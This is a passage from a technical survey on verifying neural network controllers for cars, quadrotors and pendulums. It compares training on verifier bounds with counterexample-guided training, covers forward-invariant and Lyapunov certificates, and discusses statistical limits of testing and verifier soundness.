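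The provable controller earned clearly less reward only in lane following, where it scored 214 and the best alternative scored 383. At each step the car earns e^(−d), where d measures how far its lane position, angle and speed are from the desired state. Over 500 steps, the two totals average about 0.43 and 0.77 per step. Loose bounds may have caused the gap, as in the one-variable example, where they favoured a policy that moved towards its target more slowly. The provable controller also earned less on the 3D quadrotor, but the reward there varied so much between episodes that the difference may be noise.

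This comparison probably overstates how unsafe the other controllers were, because they were not trained to make their safety provable. On the 2D quadrotor task with moving obstacles, one of them was safe from 99.6% of the sampled starts, but the verifier could not prove it safe for 50 steps from any start region. None of the five methods trains on a verifier's counterexamples, so the experiment does not compare training on bounds with the counterexample-guided loop. The proofs apply to small neural networks that approximate the physics, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons each.

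### Splitting the domain during training

Shi and colleagues directly compared training on bounds with counterexample-guided training. They trained controllers to return a system to a target state, together with a second function that certifies this behaviour. Their training method applies to any safety margin f that depends on a single state x and must be nonnegative throughout the domain.

A bound over the whole domain at once would be extremely loose, so their method, CT-BaB, uses branch and bound during training:

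1. Divide the domain into a coarse grid of boxes.
2. Compute a bound for each box, search the box for a real counterexample, and update the weights to reduce the loss.
3. After each pass through the boxes, halve every box that the bound does not prove. Choose the side to cut by computing which cut gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges, then run the full verifier on the finished controller.

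The boxes always cover the whole domain. Proved boxes stay in the training data because later updates can invalidate their proofs. Step 4 is necessary because the weights change after every batch, so proofs completed at different times may apply to different controllers.

The loss combines bounds and counterexamples. For a box B, let f_low(B) be the verifier's lower bound on the margin, and let x_B be the worst point that projected gradient descent finds in the box. Training minimises the average over all boxes of

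max(0, ε − f_low(B)) + λ · max(0, ε − f(θ, x_B)).

The first term pushes the bounds towards a proof with a small margin ε. The second penalises a real failure, or a near miss, at a specific point. It helps remove most real failures early in training, and it still acts on boxes whose bounds are too loose for a proof. In the experiments, ε and λ were both 10⁻⁴. Shi and colleagues also added a term that favours a large proven region, because a controller could otherwise satisfy the property by shrinking that region to almost nothing.

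They report these results for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane:

| System and method | Training | Verification | Total | Size of proven region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 variables, counterexamples only | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| 6 variables, CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| 8 variables, counterexamples only | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 variables, CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

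In the eight-variable task, the controller cannot observe the full state and has to estimate it from distance measurements, so four of the variables describe estimation errors. CT-BaB enlarged the proven region by a factor of 164 in this task and 16 in the six-variable task, but the regions still cover only about 0.1% and 1% of the domains used in training, respectively. On a two-variable pendulum, the proven region roughly doubled and covered 88% of the domain.

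Verification is faster partly because it reuses work done in training. Shi and colleagues gave the verifier the final set of training boxes, so it did not have to start splitting from the whole domain. For the six-variable system, this reduced the verification time from 144 seconds to 49. For the eight-variable system, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours without the boxes. This doesn't mean that the new controller was harder to verify, since the region to be verified was much larger than in the earlier work.

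These small systems required a lot of splitting. In the eight-variable task, the training data grew from 44,032 boxes to more than 20 million, even though the controller had only eight neurons in each hidden layer. At the end of training, the bounds verified 94% of these boxes, and the final verification covered another 2.7 billion pieces. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only systems with few variables, and suggest splitting on the states of the network's neurons to handle larger ones. They did not test the loss without its counterexample term, so that term's contribution is unclear.

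### The tutorial's advice and a variant that penalises size

Li and colleagues recommend the same combination in their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN. They advise making the bounds the main training objective, splitting boxes where the bounds fail, and keeping the counterexample loss as an additional safeguard. They warn that training on counterexamples alone often needs a specially designed starting point and can produce a controller that is hard to verify. Splitting also helps the search for counterexamples, because a search covers a small box more thoroughly than the whole domain.

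Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that certified training can make a 2D quadrotor controller five times faster to verify. The verification times that Shi and colleagues report imply a factor of about 80 for six variables and 11 for eight. Li and colleagues do not describe the setup behind their figure, so these factors are a poor guide to the gain on a new system. Huan Zhang co-authored the tutorial and both training methods, so results from an unconnected group would strengthen the case.

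*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a related method for robots. Shen and Chou penalise the size of the reachable set instead of its overlap with unsafe states, and gradually increase the horizon and the uncertainty about the start state. They also train the neural model of the physics this way, adding the usual prediction loss to keep it accurate.

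Penalising size requires no list of unsafe states, but it makes the quality of the bounds even more important. In the one-variable system, interval arithmetic gives a width of 2(1 + k), which is smallest at k = 0, where the policy never pushes. The exact width is 2|1 − k|, which is smallest at k = 1, where the system reaches zero in one step. Shen and Chou's tool tracks linear relations between variables, so it would find the exact width here. They evaluated it on systems with up to 72 dimensions. However, each of their planning guarantees starts from a small region around the robot's estimated current state, and proving safety from there is much easier than proving it over a large domain.

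### Choosing between points and bounds

Training on points is the natural first step when a falsifier still finds real failures. It is fast, and removing a real failure improves the policy even if no proof follows. It is also the only choice when the verifier, such as an SMT solver, returns no differentiable bound for gradient descent to reduce. If the verifier already finishes quickly, as it did on the small networks that Boetius and colleagues repaired, there is little reason to add bounds.

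Training on bounds becomes useful when falsifiers find no failures but the verifier still runs out of time. Engineers can check whether this is the case by searching each unproved box separately. If the searches find failures, the policy needs more training on points. If they find none, the verifier is probably running out of time because its bounds are loose, although a box may still contain a rare failure. Training with the bound loss can then start from the existing policy, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

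For a new controller with up to about eight state variables, the evidence favours training on both counterexamples and the verifier's bounds from early on, especially if the verifier will run more than once. For a single check of the six-variable quadrotor, training on counterexamples alone took less time in total. But if engineers adjusted the controller and verified it ten times, verification would take about 11 hours with the older method and 8 minutes with CT-BaB, assuming the adjusted controllers are as easy to verify as the first.

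Engineers should also track the reward from the moment they add the bound loss. If the reward falls while falsifiers still find no failures, the loss is probably penalising loose bounds. Smaller boxes may then restore the reward but require more computation. If the reward stays low, engineers have to choose between a longer proof and better performance, as in lane following.

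## Training a controller together with a safety certificate

The longest proof Wu and colleagues obtained covered 80 steps. To prove that a system stays safe forever, a verifier needs a forward-invariant set C, and then has to check only one step from every state in C. Engineers describe C with a certificate, usually a second neural network V that assigns a number to each state, and define C as the set of states where V(x) ≤ 0. Changing the weights of V changes the shape of C, so gradient descent can search for a set that works.

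### Safety forever from a single step

Let x′ = T(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x under the controller π, and let h(x) be a number that is at most 0 exactly when x is safe. A valid certificate meets two conditions at every state x in the domain:

1. If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
2. If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x′) ≤ 0.

Suppose a run starts at x₀ with V(x₀) ≤ 0. Condition 2 gives V(x₁) ≤ 0, then V(x₂) ≤ 0, and so on for every later state, and condition 1 makes each of these states safe. This argument also requires each next state to lie in the domain, because the verifier has checked nothing outside it.

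Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, supplies an ideal V. For a fixed controller, it is the worst value of h on the whole run from x:

V*(x) = the largest h(xₜ) over all t ≥ 0, with x₀ = x.

That worst value occurs either at x or later in the run, so V*(x) = max(h(x), V*(x′)). If V*(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0 and V*(x′) ≤ 0, which gives both conditions. V* also yields the largest possible C, because that set includes every state from which the controller stays safe. But computing V* on a grid takes time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so engineers train a network to approximate V* and then verify the network.

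A network with V(x) = 1 everywhere also meets both conditions, but its C is empty, so the proof covers no states. Engineers therefore have to report the size of C along with the proof.

### A wrong certificate for a safe controller

Let the closed loop be x′ = −x/2, with safe states |x| ≤ 1.5, and let the candidate certificate be V(x) = |x − 0.4| − 0.6. Its set C is [−0.2, 1]. The state x = 1 is in C because V is 0 there. The next state is −0.5, where V is 0.3, so the system has left C and condition 2 fails. It fails for every x in (0.4, 1], which is half of C.

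The controller is nevertheless safe. From 1, the system moves to −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and never comes near the limits. The set [−1, 1], with V(x) = |x| − 1, satisfies both conditions with the same controller, because every step halves the distance from 0. The whole safe set [−1.5, 1.5] also satisfies them.

A counterexample to condition 2 therefore refutes only the combination of controller and certificate. A different controller could also fix the violation. For example, with x′ = 0.2x, the original set [−0.2, 1] is forward invariant. A violation of condition 1 always requires a change to the certificate, since no controller can make an unsafe state safe. For condition 2, engineers can simulate the run from the counterexample. If the run reaches an unsafe state, they have to improve the controller or remove that starting state from C. If the run stays safe for a long time, the certificate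 is more likely to be the cause.

### The Lyapunov condition for stability

Engineers often want the system to settle at a target state x* as well as to stay safe. A Lyapunov function V proves this if, throughout a forward-invariant set around x*,

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(x′) < V(x) for every x ≠ x*.

In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) compares V to stored energy that is lowest at the target and falls along every run, so the system has to approach the target. For x′ = −x/2, V(x) = x² works because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. In continuous time, the condition that V falls becomes ∇V(x)·ẋ < 0, where ẋ is the rate of change of x.

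Since V never increases, the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ is forward invariant if it lies well inside the domain. If this set also lies inside the safe set, V alone proves both stability and safety. Every state in this set belongs to the region of attraction, the set of all initial states from which the system converges to x*.

The strict inequality is hard to verify near x* because V and its decrease both approach zero there, so even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof. Most methods exclude a small neighbourhood of x* and verify the rest of the domain first.

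### The loop with two networks

Abate describes training as an exchange in which a learner proposes a certificate based on a finite list of states and a verifier checks it over the whole domain. This is CEGIS with the weights of V, and possibly those of the controller, in place of the program's holes. Training usually starts with a controller that roughly works and a simple V, such as a multiple of the squared distance from x*. Each update changes the networks to reduce the violations at the stored counterexamples, and the verifier runs only when a falsifier finds no more counterexamples.

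The one-variable example shows what one update does. Write the controller as u = −kx with x′ = x + u, and the certificate as V(x) = |x − m| − r. The starting values k = 1.5, m = 0.4 and r = 0.6 give the failing combination above. At the counterexample x = 1, the loss is

V(x′) = k + m − 1 − r = 0.3.

The loss has slope 1 in k, 1 in m and −1 in r. A gradient step of size 0.1 gives k = 1.4, m = 0.3 and r = 0.7, which reduces the loss to 0. The closed loop becomes x′ = −0.4x and C becomes [−0.4, 1], which together satisfy both conditions. If the engineers keep k fixed, a step of 0.15 gives C = [−0.5, 1], which also satisfies both.

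The joint update changed the controller although nothing was wrong with the controller. The change is harmless here, but in a larger system, training with a poor certificate can make a good controller worse. One precaution is to give the controller a lower learning rate than the certificate. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* does this in one of its two examples, where the controller's learning rate is half that of V.

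Training can also remove a violation at x by raising V(x) until x is outside C. Joint methods therefore usually reward a large C, as CT-BaB does.

Abate also describes an alternative that doesn't require training a controller. A control certificate only has to show that some permitted action satisfies the condition in each state, and an optimiser finds that action while the system runs. This allows more certificates, but the system has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

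### Failing points and failing regions

The quality of the stored counterexamples affects how often the loop calls the verifier. Cersyve, a 2025 method and benchmark by Yang and colleagues, learns a neural model of the closed loop. It trains V to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi function, starting with a deliberately small C. It then fine-tunes V on violations found by projected gradient descent and periodically calls a mixed-integer verifier. If the gradient search misses a group of failures, the verifier starts too early and has to find them.

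*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, from October 2026, replaces the gradient search with a map of the violating regions. Computing an exact map is feasible only for tiny networks, so the method estimates one. It samples states, labels each as violating or not, and trains a collection of randomised decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the method keeps those that the trees consistently classify as violating, aiming to cover a chosen share of the violating volume.

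The method then samples states from these boxes and checks each one against the two conditions before training on it. A box that includes harmless states only wastes some samples, while a missing box leaves failures for the verifier to find. If the boxes yield too few violations, the method searches near the violations it already has. The verifier still provides the final proof, so errors in the map cannot produce a false certificate.

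The researchers compared both kinds of search on four Cersyve tasks and a new one in which a racing car has to pass obstacles. In every run, they trained only the certificate and kept the controller fixed. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, which computes its action as a linear function of the state, with limits on the action. V had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified share in the table is the fraction of truly safe states that lie in C. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 sampled states and counted a state as truly safe if the controller ran from it for 100 steps without a violation.

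| Task | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumerated regions | Verifier calls, gradient / regions | Total minutes, gradient / regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3.7 / 1.8 |
| Wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 1.3 / 1.0 | 97 / 21 |
| Racing car | 4 | no proof | 61.6% | – / 6.3 | timeout / 29 |
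| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 4.7 / 2.0 | 139 / 33 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 9.0 / 7.0 | 133 / 29 |

Each number is an average of three runs. The new method has a clearly higher certified share on the robot arm, and it alone produced a certificate on the racing car. On the pendulum and the wheeled robot, the shares differ by half a percentage point or less.

The paper's abstract reports larger certified regions on all benchmarks, but the region for the cart-pole was slightly smaller, by less than the variation between runs. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the boxes. The cart-pole's dynamics give the failing regions curved edges, which boxes with sides parallel to the axes fit badly. As a result, many samples contribute little to the network's training. The researchers suggest using tilted boxes, zonotopes or general polyhedra instead.

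The run times behind these averages vary widely. For gradient search on the robot arm, the mean was 7,955 seconds and the standard deviation 10,340. With three runs, one must have taken more than five hours and the other two must have averaged about 35 minutes or less, close to the new method's 29. The wheeled robot's times follow the same pattern. The main benefit on these two tasks may therefore be avoiding an occasional very slow run. The fourfold speedup on the cart-pole is more convincing because the times there vary much less.

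These numbers also conflict with the 150-minute limit the study gives for all methods. The limit may have applied to only part of a run, which makes the racing car's timeout harder to interpret.

### What the map of regions adds

To isolate the effect of the map, the researchers replaced it with uniform random sampling and allowed 5,000 training iterations. On the pendulum, random sampling needed somewhat more iterations and certified almost the same share. On the robot arm, it produced no verified certificate, while the full method needed an average of 2,129 iterations and certified 69.1%. With six state variables, failing regions can occupy such a small part of the space that uniform samples rarely hit them.

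Gradient search took 2,014 iterations on the pendulum, slightly more than random sampling. The map still helped when V was enlarged to 64 neurons per layer. Using enumerated regions instead of gradient search cut the average from 965 iterations to 496 with the mixed-integer verifier, and from 906 to 609 with α,β-CROWN. The study varied the verifier and the network size only on the pendulum, its easiest task.

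### The certificate as a shield on a racing car

A shield can also use a verified certificate V to check another controller's actions. At each step, this nominal controller proposes an action, and the shield predicts the next state. If V is at most 0 in that state, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the shield substitutes the action of the backup controller for which the verifier proved V. Either way, the next state lies in C, so a car that starts in C stays safe, provided the model matches the real car.

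This method was tested on RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car. The certificate's four variables are the car's sideways error, its heading error, and the free space on each side. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the nominal controller collided every time and the backup controller collided four times. The shielded car had no collisions, and the shield intervened 58% of the time on average.

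The proof covers the backup controller, but only for starts inside C and for a model in which the free room never changes. The simulation included obstacles, sensing errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, so the controller's four collisions do not contradict the proof. The shielded car's better record may not be due entirely to the certificate, because the car could also brake when it left the certified set.

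Five runs without a collision are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a collision rate as high as 45%. The researchers also tested the real car on a track that was new to it, once without obstacles and once with six, and it avoided all six.

### How much does training the controller add?

Every certificate in that study depends on a controller that training never improved. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, measured what joint training adds on a pendulum with limited torque. Their certificate has to hold under disturbances. If d is the disturbance and e the deviation from the target, it requires two things of every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every permitted disturbance:

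V(x′) ≤ ρ, and V(x′) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖².

The first makes the set forward invariant. Adding up the second over a whole run, and using the fact that V is never negative, gives

the sum of ‖e‖² ≤ γ² · (the sum of ‖d‖²) + V(x₀).

The deviations can therefore be large only if the disturbances or the initial value of V are large. The constant γ determines how strong this guarantee is, and Junnarkar and colleagues set it to a permissive 100. With the disturbance at its limit of 0.075 newton metres, the bound allows a typical deviation of 7.5, a figure that combines angle in radians and angular velocity in radians per second.

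A second experiment had no disturbance, but the actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. Training used random states and violations found by a gradient search, and α,β-CROWN ran only after training. The table gives the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

| What they trained | Area, disturbance | Area, uncertain torque | Total minutes |
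|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, older matrix-based proof | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| Nothing, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9 / 21 |
| Certificate only | 10.8 | 7.1 | 36 / 106 |
| Controller and certificate | 12.5 | 8.1 | 32 / 115 |

The paper's main result is a certified region 78 times larger than the older method's, but most of the increase came from changing the verifier. Replacing the older proof with α,β-CROWN enlarged the region 51-fold before any training. Training the certificate then enlarged it by about a third, and training the controller as well added another 16%. With uncertain torque, these two training gains were 17% and 14%.

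Joint training took about as long as training the certificate alone. To keep the certified region from shrinking, Junnarkar and colleagues chose "anchor" states in and just beyond the initial region, and penalised the networks whenever an anchor lay outside the current region. The initial controller came from a classical design method and already worked well, so joint training might help more when the starting controller is poor, but results from one pendulum are not enough to tell.

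### Shrinking the region after training

A good starting point may matter more than the search for counterexamples. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*. They train the controller and a Lyapunov function together from the start, but use counterexamples only in the second stage.

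In the first stage, V learns to approximate a function that Zubov's theorem links to the region of attraction. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral covers the whole run from x, the target is 0, and a and p are positive constants. If the system settles quickly, the integral is small and W is close to 0. If the integral is infinite, as it is for a run that never settles, W equals 1. The states with W below 1 make up the region of attraction, so the current V gives an estimate of that region while training continues.

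The method uses this estimate to pick training states from both inside and outside the region. Training only on states outside would make the region collapse towards the target, and nothing would push it to grow if all the states came from inside. On the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training domain, so uniform sampling would pick almost no states inside it. The method also simulates runs and enlarges the training domain to include the farthest states that converging runs visit.

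The second stage fine-tunes both networks on violations found by a gradient search. Li and colleagues tested the stages separately and together on a cart-pole and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The second stage alone never produced a working controller. With the first stage alone, all sampled trajectories converged, but the gradient search still found violations in every trained controller. With both stages, the search found no violations in any training run, and every cart-pole run also led to a formal proof.

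Small counterexamples can remain after training. Li and colleagues exclude them by changing the claim instead of the networks. The verifier has to show that the certificate V decreases wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, and that no run starting below c₂ leaves through the edge of the domain. The lower threshold c₁ excludes the difficult region around the target from the decrease condition. Every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the small set where V ≤ c₁ and stays there.

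Suppose c₁ is 0.05 and c₂ is 0.9, and the verifier finds a violation at a state where V is 0.87. The verifier lowers c₂ to just below 0.87 and continues. The parts of the domain it has already verified stay verified because the new claim covers fewer states. Bisection, the older approach, repeats the whole verification for every candidate threshold.

This gives up little when violations lie close to a threshold. If V were 0.5 at the violation, the certified region would lose every state where V exceeds 0.5, and further training would be better. In Li and colleagues' examples, the neighbourhood below c₁ took up less than 0.1% of the certified region.

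On the cart-pole, all five runs ended in a formal proof, and the average region was about 330 times larger than the one CT-BaB found in its single success out of five. But one such proof took 21 hours. For three systems with six state variables, the only evidence for the full region is that a strong gradient search found no violation. One of these systems is the quadrotor, for which the paper makes its largest claim, a region 150,000 times bigger than before.

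For that quadrotor, Li and colleagues did prove that the smaller set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant. They had to check only a very thin band just above 0.2, because a run cannot leave the set without crossing it. The check took 58 hours and does not show that runs converge inside the set. With 12 state variables, the search kept finding violations even after long training, although more than a million sampled runs all converged.

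### When engineers have data instead of equations

All these proofs require a model of the system. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes that the engineers know which terms can appear in the equations but not their coefficients:

ẋ = A·Z(x, u).

Here Z lists candidate terms such as x₁, u and x₁x₃, and A is an unknown matrix. With enough varied measurements and no noise, linear algebra gives A exactly. The first example uses six terms and 300 measurements of the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos with three state variables. The second uses 50 measurements of a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air.

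The method then trains the controller and a Lyapunov function together, using dReal as the verifier. When dReal returns a box of states that may violate a Lyapunov condition, the method samples states around the box and stores only those that do. In both examples, dReal eventually proved the conditions everywhere except in a small ball around the target.

Inside that ball, the closed loop behaves almost like a linear system, which has a simple quadratic Lyapunov function. This function remains valid out to a distance that depends on how strongly the system deviates from its linear approximation. The proof is complete if the excluded ball's radius is smaller than a threshold computed from that distance. The radius was 0.1 and the threshold 0.83 for the Lorenz system, and 0.04 and 0.062 for the magnet.

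The curvature values used are the largest measured at sampled points, so they could be lower than the true maximum. If the true values for the magnet were about 54% higher, the threshold would fall to the size of the ball and the argument would fail. In the Lorenz example, the values could be eight times higher before that happened. Bounding the curvature with interval arithmetic would remove the reliance on sampling.

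With noisy measurements, many matrices A fit the data, and the certificate has to work for all of them. Let g be the gradient of V, f̂(x) the rate of change that the fitted model predicts, and r(x) a vector that measures how errors in the data affect this prediction. If a known matrix Δ limits the total noise, it is enough to prove

2g·f̂(x) + α‖Δᵀg‖² + ‖r(x)‖²/α < 0

for some α > 0. The last two terms are never negative, so V has to decrease by an extra margin. The margin comes from the inequality 2ab ≤ αa² + b²/α, which bounds the worst effect that the noise can have. Training adjusts α along with the two networks. If the noise is too large, no controller and certificate may satisfy the condition, and the engineers then need better measurements before further training can help.

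## Measuring whether the whole policy became safer

After retraining a policy, engineers may claim that the known counterexamples are gone, that a new search finds fewer failures, or that the property now holds over the whole domain. Each claim needs its own measure and comparison.

| Claim | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The known counterexamples are gone | Share of stored counterexamples that the new policy passes, and the smallest margin among them | The old policy must still fail on them in the same simulator |
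| A fresh search finds fewer failures | Failure rate over new random starts, or failures found with a fixed amount of search | The same search on the old policy and on a copy that trained equally long without counterexamples |
| The property holds over the domain | A proof, or the share of the domain or number of steps proved so far | The same verifier, settings and memory limit for every policy |

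Passing the stored counterexamples is weak evidence that the whole policy became safer, because the policy was trained on exactly those cases. In an earlier example, a policy failed for every x between 0.775 and 0.825. If the stored list contains only x = 0.8, retraining can fix the policy at that point and leave failures at 0.78 and 0.82. Testing a few hundred new points around each counterexample would reveal these remaining failures.

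A fresh search is more informative, but training against a falsifier can make failures harder to find without removing them. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced this effect on purpose by training 26 small classifiers to give a wrong answer at ten planted inputs each and the right answer at every other input that a gradient attack tried. All 260 planted errors were real, but strong attacks found no counterexample for 206 of them, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Ordinary adversarial training does not train the model to keep chosen errors, so the effect should be weaker. Engineers should still measure the result using random starts and a falsifier that played no part in training.

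The copy trained without counterexamples is needed because a retrained policy has had more training than the old one. With only a before-and-after comparison, we couldn't separate the effect of the counterexamples from the effect of the extra training.

Partial proofs also need careful interpretation, because the number of proved steps depends on the verifier as well as the policy. König and colleagues verified each of their cart-pole trees with and without the branches that never affect its actions. The two versions behave identically, but the mean number of verified steps was 64.1 with those branches and 63.5 without them, because rounding near the cuts depends on the tree's layout.

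### VESPA's controlled experiment

The main controlled test of counterexamples for decision-tree policies is the VESPA experiment of November 2026. VESPA starts half of its training episodes from regions that lead to failure. König and colleagues compared it with a control that runs the same loop but starts every episode from the ordinary start states. Both use the same verifier, training algorithm, penalty for falling on the cart-pole task, and rule for accepting a new policy, and both train for 100,000 simulated steps per round.

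The cart-pole experiment used 12 trained trees, each in a pruned and an unpruned version. Both methods were run twice on every version, which gave 48 pairs of runs with up to 11 rounds each.

| Cart-pole | VESPA | Same loop without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean verified steps at the start | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| After 1 round | at least 79.0 | at least 70.7 |
| After 2 rounds | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 |
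| After the last round | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Runs that ended because the verifier ran out of memory | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Runs with a proof for all 200 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Mean return at the end (496 at the start) | 423 | 477 |

Much of the gain did not depend on counterexamples. After the last round, the control had gained 21.4 steps, about three quarters of VESPA's 28.9. After two rounds, it had gained only half as much as VESPA. The clearest benefit of the counterexamples was speed, since the control needed ten rounds to reach the level VESPA reached in two.

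The final difference of 7.5 steps is hard to interpret. When the verifier runs out of memory, the steps proved so far give only a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. VESPA's runs reached the memory limit more often, so the table may understate its lead. The comparison after three rounds is more useful because fewer runs had been cut short. VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs at that point and behind in 5.

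The control's own gain could have come from more training, the penalty for falling, the rule that a new policy replaces the current one only if its proof is at least as long, or a combination of these. That rule can raise the average by itself. Suppose each round of training is equally likely to make the proof 10 steps longer or 10 steps shorter. The training has no effect on average, but keeping only the policies with longer proofs adds an average of 5 steps per round, or 55 over 11 rounds. König and colleagues applied the rule in every run, so their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of further training. Another set of runs that kept every new policy would separate the two.

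Engineers can, however, legitimately use proofs to choose among policies. If they instead pick the best of 11 policies by failure rate in a random test, luck probably accounts for part of the winner's score, so the winner needs a new test. But a proof stays valid however many other policies they tried.

It is less clear that the cart-pole policies became safer overall. VESPA's average return fell by 73, and since return counts the steps before a failure, the average run became 73 steps shorter. The median return was still 492, so a minority of policies got much worse. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because training episodes ended at step 200. They did not report how often the retrained policies fail within 200 steps in sampled runs, so there is little evidence about safety between the end of the proofs and step 200.

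Some proofs may also be longer because the trees became easier to verify. König and colleagues took the part of the start region that led to the first reported failure, divided it into 16 pieces, and verified each piece separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece passed the step where the original proof had stopped, so the reported failure was spurious. They argue that spurious failures did little harm to training, since the counterexamples helped. But the number of verified steps then partly measures how loose the verifier's bounds are. The experiment also left out 13 trees for which the first verification ran out of memory before finding a failure, so its results apply only to trees the verifier could handle.

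On the valley task, six trees, again in two versions, and five repetitions gave 60 pairs of runs with up to five rounds each. Initially, the verifier could prove success within 200 steps for an average of 55.7% of the start region. VESPA ended with a proof for the whole region in 53 runs, and the control, which used no counterexamples, did so in 46. The average proved share rose to 99.6% with VESPA and 99.2% with the control, so almost all of the gain came from further training and selection.

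Even the difference between 53 and 46 could be chance. Both methods succeeded in 42 pairs, so VESPA alone succeeded in 11 and the control alone in 4. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The pairs are also not fully independent, because they come from only six trees. With pruned trees, the methods did almost equally well, with 26 and 25 proofs in 30 runs. Where both succeeded, VESPA needed 2.2 rounds and the control 2.7.

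The valley results are stronger evidence of safety than the cart-pole results. The mean return rose from 84 to 92 with both methods, so neither method gained proofs by lowering performance. König and colleagues also simulated 1,024 runs from each of 2,737 start regions that the verifier could not prove safe for the original trees, and 98.6% of those regions contained a real failure. Here the proved share is a good measure of how much of the start region is safe.

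### How rarely a test finds a rare fault

One of the cart-pole trees failed from 12 of 10⁸ sampled start states, which suggests a failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that a test of 1,000 episodes reveals at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012,

or about 1 in 8,300. The count of 12 is itself partly luck. A 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 6 to 21, so the chance lies between roughly 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 4,800.

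By the 3/N rule, a test of 1,000 episodes without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 25,000 times the estimated rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers would need 5.8 million episodes for a 50% chance of seeing one failure and 25 million for a 95% chance. If the policy ran a million times a day, the fault would still cause a failure about every eight days.

Showing that retraining reduced such a rate takes even more runs. Suppose the retrained tree fails from 5 of 10⁸ new start states, compared with 12 of 10⁸ for the original tree. If the true rate had not changed, counts at least this far apart would still occur about 14% of the time. No failures in 10⁸ new starts would be strong evidence of improvement, but the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10⁸.

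Engineers can run fewer tests by sampling where the failures are. If all 12 failing starts lay in a box that fills one ten-thousandth of the start region, 10,000 starts drawn from that box would produce about as many failures as 10⁸ drawn from the whole region. Sampling only from the box tests whether the repair worked there, but it leaves the rest of the start region untested, including places where the retraining may have caused new failures.

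Large random tests are still worth running when a simulator is fast. König and colleagues also checked 21 trees they extracted from neural policies with an older method, VIPER. They sampled 10⁸ starting states per tree and found real failures within 200 steps for 20 of the trees.

### What a correct proof leaves out

A proof covers only the modelled system, and the one-variable example shows how much modelling error it can tolerate. With the policy u = −0.8x, let the true next state be

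x′ = x + u + w = 0.2x + w,

where w is everything the model omits. For x in [−1, 1], the size of x′ is at most 0.2 + |w|, so the system stays in [−1, 1] as long as |w| never exceeds 0.8. If the motor pushes 2.6 times as hard as commanded, however, the true system is x′ = −1.08x, and it swings further out at every step. The proof for the original model would still be mathematically correct.

Engineers can include a range for w in the verified model and compare that range with the prediction errors they measure on the real system. But finitely many measurements cannot prove that w always stays in its range, so the guarantee for the real system remains partly statistical, even though the proof for the model is exact.

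The property may also fail to express what the engineers want. In the cart-pole task, each of the four state variables starts between −0.05 and 0.05, so a proof doesn't cover a pole that starts at an angle of 0.06. Earlier proofs for the valley task covered only 15–30% of the start positions that König and colleagues used. A simpler mistake is to specify a domain that contains no states, which makes every property hold. Engineers can catch some of these errors by checking that the domain contains a few known states and that the verifier rejects a policy that always pushes left.

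The VNN-LIB file format can add ambiguity. According to Ladner and colleagues, its first version had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

Another limit is that a bounded proof covers only a fixed number of steps. König and colleagues proved all six of their high-return trees safe for 10 steps, the length used in an earlier proof for cart-pole, but at least two of the trees have real failures before step 200.

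### Testing the verifier itself

All of this assumes the verifier works correctly, but verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. Nobody knows the right answer to most hard benchmark problems, so competitions check the tools' answers against one another. This check can't expose a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, a type of image network. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

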